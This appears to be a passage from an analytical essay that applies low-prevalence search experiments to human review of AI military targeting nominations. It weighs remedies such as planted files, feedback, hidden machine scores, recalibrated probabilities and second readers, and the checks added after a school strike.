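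It would also need many confirmed outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in precision from 90% to 93%, each group would need about 1,350 approved people whose status the army had established. A court can learn from its own files whether someone missed a hearing, but an army would have to establish the status of 2,700 people, many of them in places it doesn't control, using investigators who don't know which group each person was in. This would be easiest with a list of people to arrest, because the army could question them in custody and check with their employers what work they do.

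## Changes to review that have been tested

Psychologists have tested several ways to help people miss fewer rare items, mostly with students and volunteers who searched for cancers, weapons or letters. In a list of nominations that is 90% correct, the rare item is the wrong nomination, so approving one corresponds to missing a cancer, and rejecting a correct nomination corresponds to a false alarm. None of these experiments used targeting files, so the conclusions about targeting below are inferences, and the worked examples use invented rates.

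### Making the rare item more common

Wolfe and colleagues had people screen 1,000 simulated X-rays of luggage, 2% of which contained a weapon. During the session they inserted ten bursts of 40 bags, half of them with weapons, and gave feedback on each of these bags. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people then missed no more weapons in the ordinary bags than in the bursts, but they raised more false alarms and their d′ stayed about the same. Later studies of baggage screeners and of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, found that bursts improved d′ as well. The effect wears off within a few dozen trials.

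Experimenters can also scatter extra targets through the session. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. About half of the students also did a version with 50 "probes" mixed in, each of which contained a T and came with feedback. The others saw their 50 extra displays in a single burst. Both methods helped students find more of the ordinary Ts, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

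The benefit was narrow, though. When people had to look for both Ts and Os, probes helped most with whichever letter they contained more often. Eye tracking suggested that probes drew people's eyes towards items that resembled the frequent probe, without making them inspect more items. An army that planted only files with wrong phone numbers might therefore teach its analysts to spot wrong phone numbers without helping them catch a mistake like the taxi driver's case.

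A further experiment suggested that probes work by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback matters less. Feedback would probably matter more in an analyst's work, because an analyst who rejects a planted file can't be sure she was right until somebody tells her, whereas a student who spots a T knows that it is a T.

Many countries require airports to do something similar, using software that inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. An officer who spots the picture learns at once that it was a test. Officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Airports mainly use the test images to train and monitor staff. The results with letters suggest that the images may also help officers find real weapons, but only weapons that resemble those in the images.

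*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether extra images could replace a second reader. In its simulation, 4% of images contained a target. Under double reading, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. Under the alternative, only one person did the first reading, and the time saved was used for "catch trials", extra images that always contained a target. These raised the share of images with a target to 44%, which takes about 71 catch trials for every 100 real images.

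With catch trials, people searched for 23 seconds instead of 14 before calling an image empty. They probably found more targets but probably raised more false alarms. In a second experiment, whose targets looked more like tumours, the rates of hits and false alarms both rose again, and d′ was about the same as with double reading. The researchers decided against recommending a clinical trial. Only 13 people did the first reading under both arrangements in each experiment, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

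### Planting false nominations

Suppose an army has 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, and mixes in files that it knows to be false. The table assumes that each reviewer fully adjusts her criterion to the new mix, using the formula given earlier for the best criterion. It counts only her decisions on the 1,000 real files.

| Reviewer's d′ | False files added | Non-members approved | Members rejected |
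|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0 | 34 | 15 |
| 2.6 | 200 | 20 | 39 |
| 2.6 | 800 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 96 | 3 |
| 1 | 200 | 73 | 49 |
| 1 | 800 | 31 | 278 |

With 800 added files, half of the files the good reviewer reads are false, and she approves 10 non-members instead of 34. But she also rejects 75 more members and, at half an hour a file, spends another 400 hours reading. Adding only 200 files achieves more than half of the reduction in approved non-members with a quarter of the extra reading.

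The trade-off is much worse for the reviewer with a d′ of 1. With 800 added files, she rejects 65 more non-members but also 275 more members, because the planted files lead her to require more evidence but don't provide any.

Real reviewers would probably adjust less than the formula assumes. But people in the catch-trial experiments seem to have adjusted even though the researchers had told them about the extra images, so an army might not need to deceive its analysts. On the list of 10,890, where only one nomination in 12 is true, planting false files would make true ones rarer still, and analysts would reject more real members. The army would have to plant true nominations to recover real members that analysts would otherwise reject.

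### Feedback, pledges and reminders

Changing what people believe about their own performance also shifts their criterion. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, untrained volunteers searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. The researchers falsely told one group of 20 that they were missing about 40% of the cancers and that most people missed 20%. That group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, with no reliable change in d′. Telling people that they missed only about 16% made no detectable difference.

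In another experiment, the researchers gave false feedback about both kinds of error, hoping to reduce both. Misses didn't fall, and false alarms rose.

An army could make its analysts stricter by telling them that they approve too many false nominations. It should base this feedback on their real results on planted files, because analysts who caught the army lying would have good reason to ignore what it told them afterward. As in the experiment, the analysts would probably also reject more true nominations.

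Appeals to conscience had mixed results. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses in a search for letters but not in a search for cancers. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers. A targeting analyst already knows that lives depend on her decision, so a reminder may add little. Holbrook's volunteers received such a reminder and still often deferred to the robot.

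### Judging first, seeing the machine's answer later

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested whether people do better if they answer before seeing the machine's advice. Twenty untrained volunteers read 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions, 10% of which contained a cancer. A red box marked the cancer in 60% of those images, marked the wrong place in 20% and was missing from the other 20%. A box also appeared on a quarter of the healthy images. In one session, any box appeared with the image from the start. In the other, volunteers answered first, then saw the image again with any box and gave a final answer.

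Volunteers missed 21% of the cancers when they judged each image before seeing the boxes, and 29% when the boxes were there from the start. The improvement came from images in which the box marked the wrong place. When the box was right, judging first raised the miss rate from 6% to 11%, perhaps because people stuck to their original answer. They didn't search carefully again, since the second look averaged about half a second, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first.

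Judging first made no detectable difference on healthy images that the machine had wrongly boxed. These images are the closest match to a false nomination, because a person has to overrule the machine's false alarm. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that analysts would reject more false nominations if the score were hidden until they had decided. Hiding it would still leave a record of their unaided judgement, which the army could use to count how often analysts abandoned a correct rejection after seeing the score.

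Even with the score hidden, the analyst knows that the machine flagged every man in her queue. The army could conceal this only by adding residents the machine hadn't flagged. That would give her more to read, and most of the added residents would be much easier to clear than a taxi driver who works for fighters.

In another of Kunar's experiments, volunteers could choose whether to see the boxes, and they asked for them on only 34% of the images. Their false alarm rate was 17%, compared with 30% when the boxes always appeared, but they missed 32% of the cancers instead of 26%. Kunar's preferred explanation for the drop in false alarms is that the volunteers often didn't see the misleading boxes. When they asked for the box on a healthy image, they raised more false alarms than when it appeared automatically.

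### Warning people that the machine errs

A mild warning seems to have no effect. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) told some volunteers that the red computer-aided detection (CAD) boxes could cause them to miss a cancer, and told others that the boxes greatly helped people find one. The two groups made the same mistakes. In the next experiment, the warning said that the boxes were often wrong and that volunteers should "IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them".

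When half of the images showed cancer, people who received this stronger warning raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers if a box was wrong. They didn't miss more cancers if the box was right. When 10% of the images showed cancer, the warning again reduced false alarms on healthy images with a box but didn't reduce misses.

The fall in false alarms is the most encouraging result here for targeting, because those volunteers rejected more of the machine's mistakes. But Kunar and Watson compared those volunteers with people who were told that the boxes were accurate and asked to use them. No group received neutral instructions, so the encouragement, rather than the warning, may explain some of the difference. Even people told to ignore the boxes made more mistakes when a box was wrong.

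If nine in ten of a machine's nominations are right, an army could tell analysts that about one in ten is wrong and describe the usual mistakes, such as nominating drivers, relatives who share a phone and men who have left the group. It couldn't honestly say that the machine is "often" wrong, and it can't sensibly tell analysts to ignore the flag that put a file in front of them. It is not known whether the one-in-ten warning would work, and the failure of the mild warning is a reason for doubt. Removing a vendor's praise from the training material would be an easy first step.

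### Asking for a probability instead of yes or no

The second study by Epping and colleagues used DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants looked at white blood cells, 20% of which were blasts. A third of the images came with feedback. For some participants, 20% of the feedback images were blasts, as in the rest of the set, and for others 50% were. Some participants answered yes or no, and others used a slider to give the probability that a cell was a blast.

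Balanced feedback had much the same effect as the bursts. Participants whose feedback images were 50% blasts missed fewer blasts among the remaining images and mistook more healthy cells for blasts.

The researchers also recalibrated the probabilities by comparing each person's answers with the truth on the feedback images. They fitted two numbers, α and β, in the formula

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

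where p is the probability the person gave and f(p) is the corrected one. A positive β raises the estimates of someone who habitually guesses too low, and an α above 1 makes cautious estimates more extreme. The researchers then averaged the answers of nine people and, in one version, recalibrated the average as well. The table gives approximate results for participants whose feedback images contained 20% blasts, with any probability above 50% counting as "blast".

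| Who answered, and how | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes or no, or raw probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated | 60% | 3% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually | 55% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually and as a group | 9% | 3% |

More accurate probabilities led one person to miss more blasts, probably because of the 50% cut-off. If 20% of cells are blasts and a cell's appearance is three times as likely in a blast as in a healthy cell, the correct probability is only 43%, so the cell counts as healthy. Nine people who each lean towards "blast" provide stronger evidence than one, but a plain average doesn't reflect that. In one example, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. Recalibrating the average corrected the underestimate.

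In a targeting queue, the same problem would favour approval. Suppose 90% of the men nominated are members, and an analyst finds evidence about one of them that is three times as likely for a non-member as for a member. The correct probability that he is a member is still 75%. With a cut-off of 50%, the army would approve him as a target despite this evidence, and recalibrating the analyst's estimates wouldn't change that.

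The remedy is to record the reviewer's probability estimate and set the cut-off for approval separately. If the army applied a 90% cut-off to the good reviewer's estimates for this list, it would approve 10 non-members and reject 90 members. Using 800 planted files gives the same numbers, because both methods amount to a neutral criterion. The army would still need some planted files to check her estimates, but far fewer. It would also have to state openly how sure it wants to be before it attacks somebody.

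Analysts might start writing "91%" for every man they would previously have approved, particularly if their superiors want more targets. Epping's participants had no such incentive, because the app scored their probabilities against the truth. If nine analysts read the same phone records and make the same mistake about the taxi driver, recalibrating the group's average would make the army more confident in that mistake.

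### Changing who reviews, and how much

Adding a second reader has had mixed results, partly because both readers usually see the same image. Kunar describes earlier work in which two people who read a mammogram together in the same room had a higher d′, while two who read it separately mainly changed their criterion. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites Wolfe's finding that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too.

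A second reader with different evidence should do better. Suppose the good reviewer has approved 885 members and 34 non-members from the list of 1,000. A colleague then asks local sources what each approved man does for a living, and approves 95% of the members and 20% of the non-members. The final list has 841 members and 7 non-members, so the army has wrongly rejected 59 members. With 800 planted files, it wrongly rejected 90 members and left 10 non-members on the list. The colleague has to investigate 919 people, which may take longer than reading 800 files, but her work adds information instead of only making the first reviewer stricter.

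An army could also assign somebody to argue against every nomination. The nearest experimental evidence comes from changing the searchers' task. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, one team asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present, and the prevalence effect disappeared. The effect came back when another team then asked people whether the item they had picked was a target.

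An opponent who must name the strongest reason for doubt in every file is doing something like the picking task, and might well notice the taxi licence. But an approver who has heard 1,000 objections, 900 of them to men who really were members, may learn to dismiss them all. The army could require somebody to resolve each serious objection with new evidence before approval. The second reader would then use the objections to decide where to look.

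A cap on nominations per reviewer protects the time for such work. CSIS reports that the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran were ten times as many as were possible before Maven. If each of the 13,000 targets in the first month had needed one half-hour review, and an analyst could do 16 a day, about 27 analysts would have been enough. The estimate leaves out rejected nominations and any second reader, but the number is small for a large military. The obstacle to a cap may be the software's purpose, since Feldstein told O'Connor that such systems mainly serve to generate as many potential targets as possible.

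Extra time alone has not worked well in tests. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly. Forcing them to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, nor did splitting the image in half. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't even make their search more thorough. A cap is therefore more likely to help if analysts use the extra time to get new evidence than if they reread the same file.

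An army that meets its cap by keeping only the highest scores has in effect made its threshold stricter. As in the earlier example, a smaller share of the people on the list are non-members, but the machine misses more members and the reviewer catches a smaller share of the remaining errors. Those errors are probably also harder to recognise, since the non-members with the highest scores look most like members. A stricter threshold therefore works best combined with evidence that the machine didn't score.

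### The checks added after Minab

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, responded to the strike on the school by adding more AI to its review. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command also uses more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

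A second machine that relies on the same outdated entry as the first will repeat its mistake, so the new software must use a different source to catch it. In this case, Just Security reports that the school had been visible online for years and that open-source satellite images showed its civilian use by February 2026. Some targeting experts favour an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

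Computer vision software should compare satellite images of every site, because a comparison that runs only when a reviewer is already suspicious can't catch errors that look normal to her. Military experts told Semafor, for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would have asked for this comparison. It is unclear whether anyone did.

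In the earlier example, about 96 of the 1,000 military sites that nobody had checked for ten years had become civilian. Suppose software compares every entry with a recent image and flags 80% of the converted sites and 5% of those still in military use. Analysts then receive a list of about 122 sites, 77 of them converted. Converted sites are rare among the original 1,000 but make up most of this shorter list, so analysts have good reason to expect them and look for them.

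British mammogram readers found far fewer cancers when their software failed to mark them. Analysts may likewise treat the 878 sites without a query as cleared, though 19 of them are civilian. Suppose an analyst working alone would catch half of the 96 converted sites and miss 48. With the software, if she catches 90% of the converted sites it queries but only 10% of those it doesn't, she misses about 25. The check is still worth having, even though it makes her much less careful with the sites it doesn't query.

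If the software had only reread the database, it would have queried none of the 96. If this had falsely reassured her to the same degree, she would have let 86 through, which is worse than having no second machine.

The new checks also leave the original record unchanged. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can't correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases. Unless a person updates the entry after a query, the same school can appear on the next list, and another analyst will have to catch the error.

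Central Command has published no figures on how many outdated entries the changes have caught. It could test the changes without waiting for another strike by taking sites it already knows have become schools or clinics, restoring their old military labels in a copy of the database, and counting how many of those labels the software and the analysts catch.
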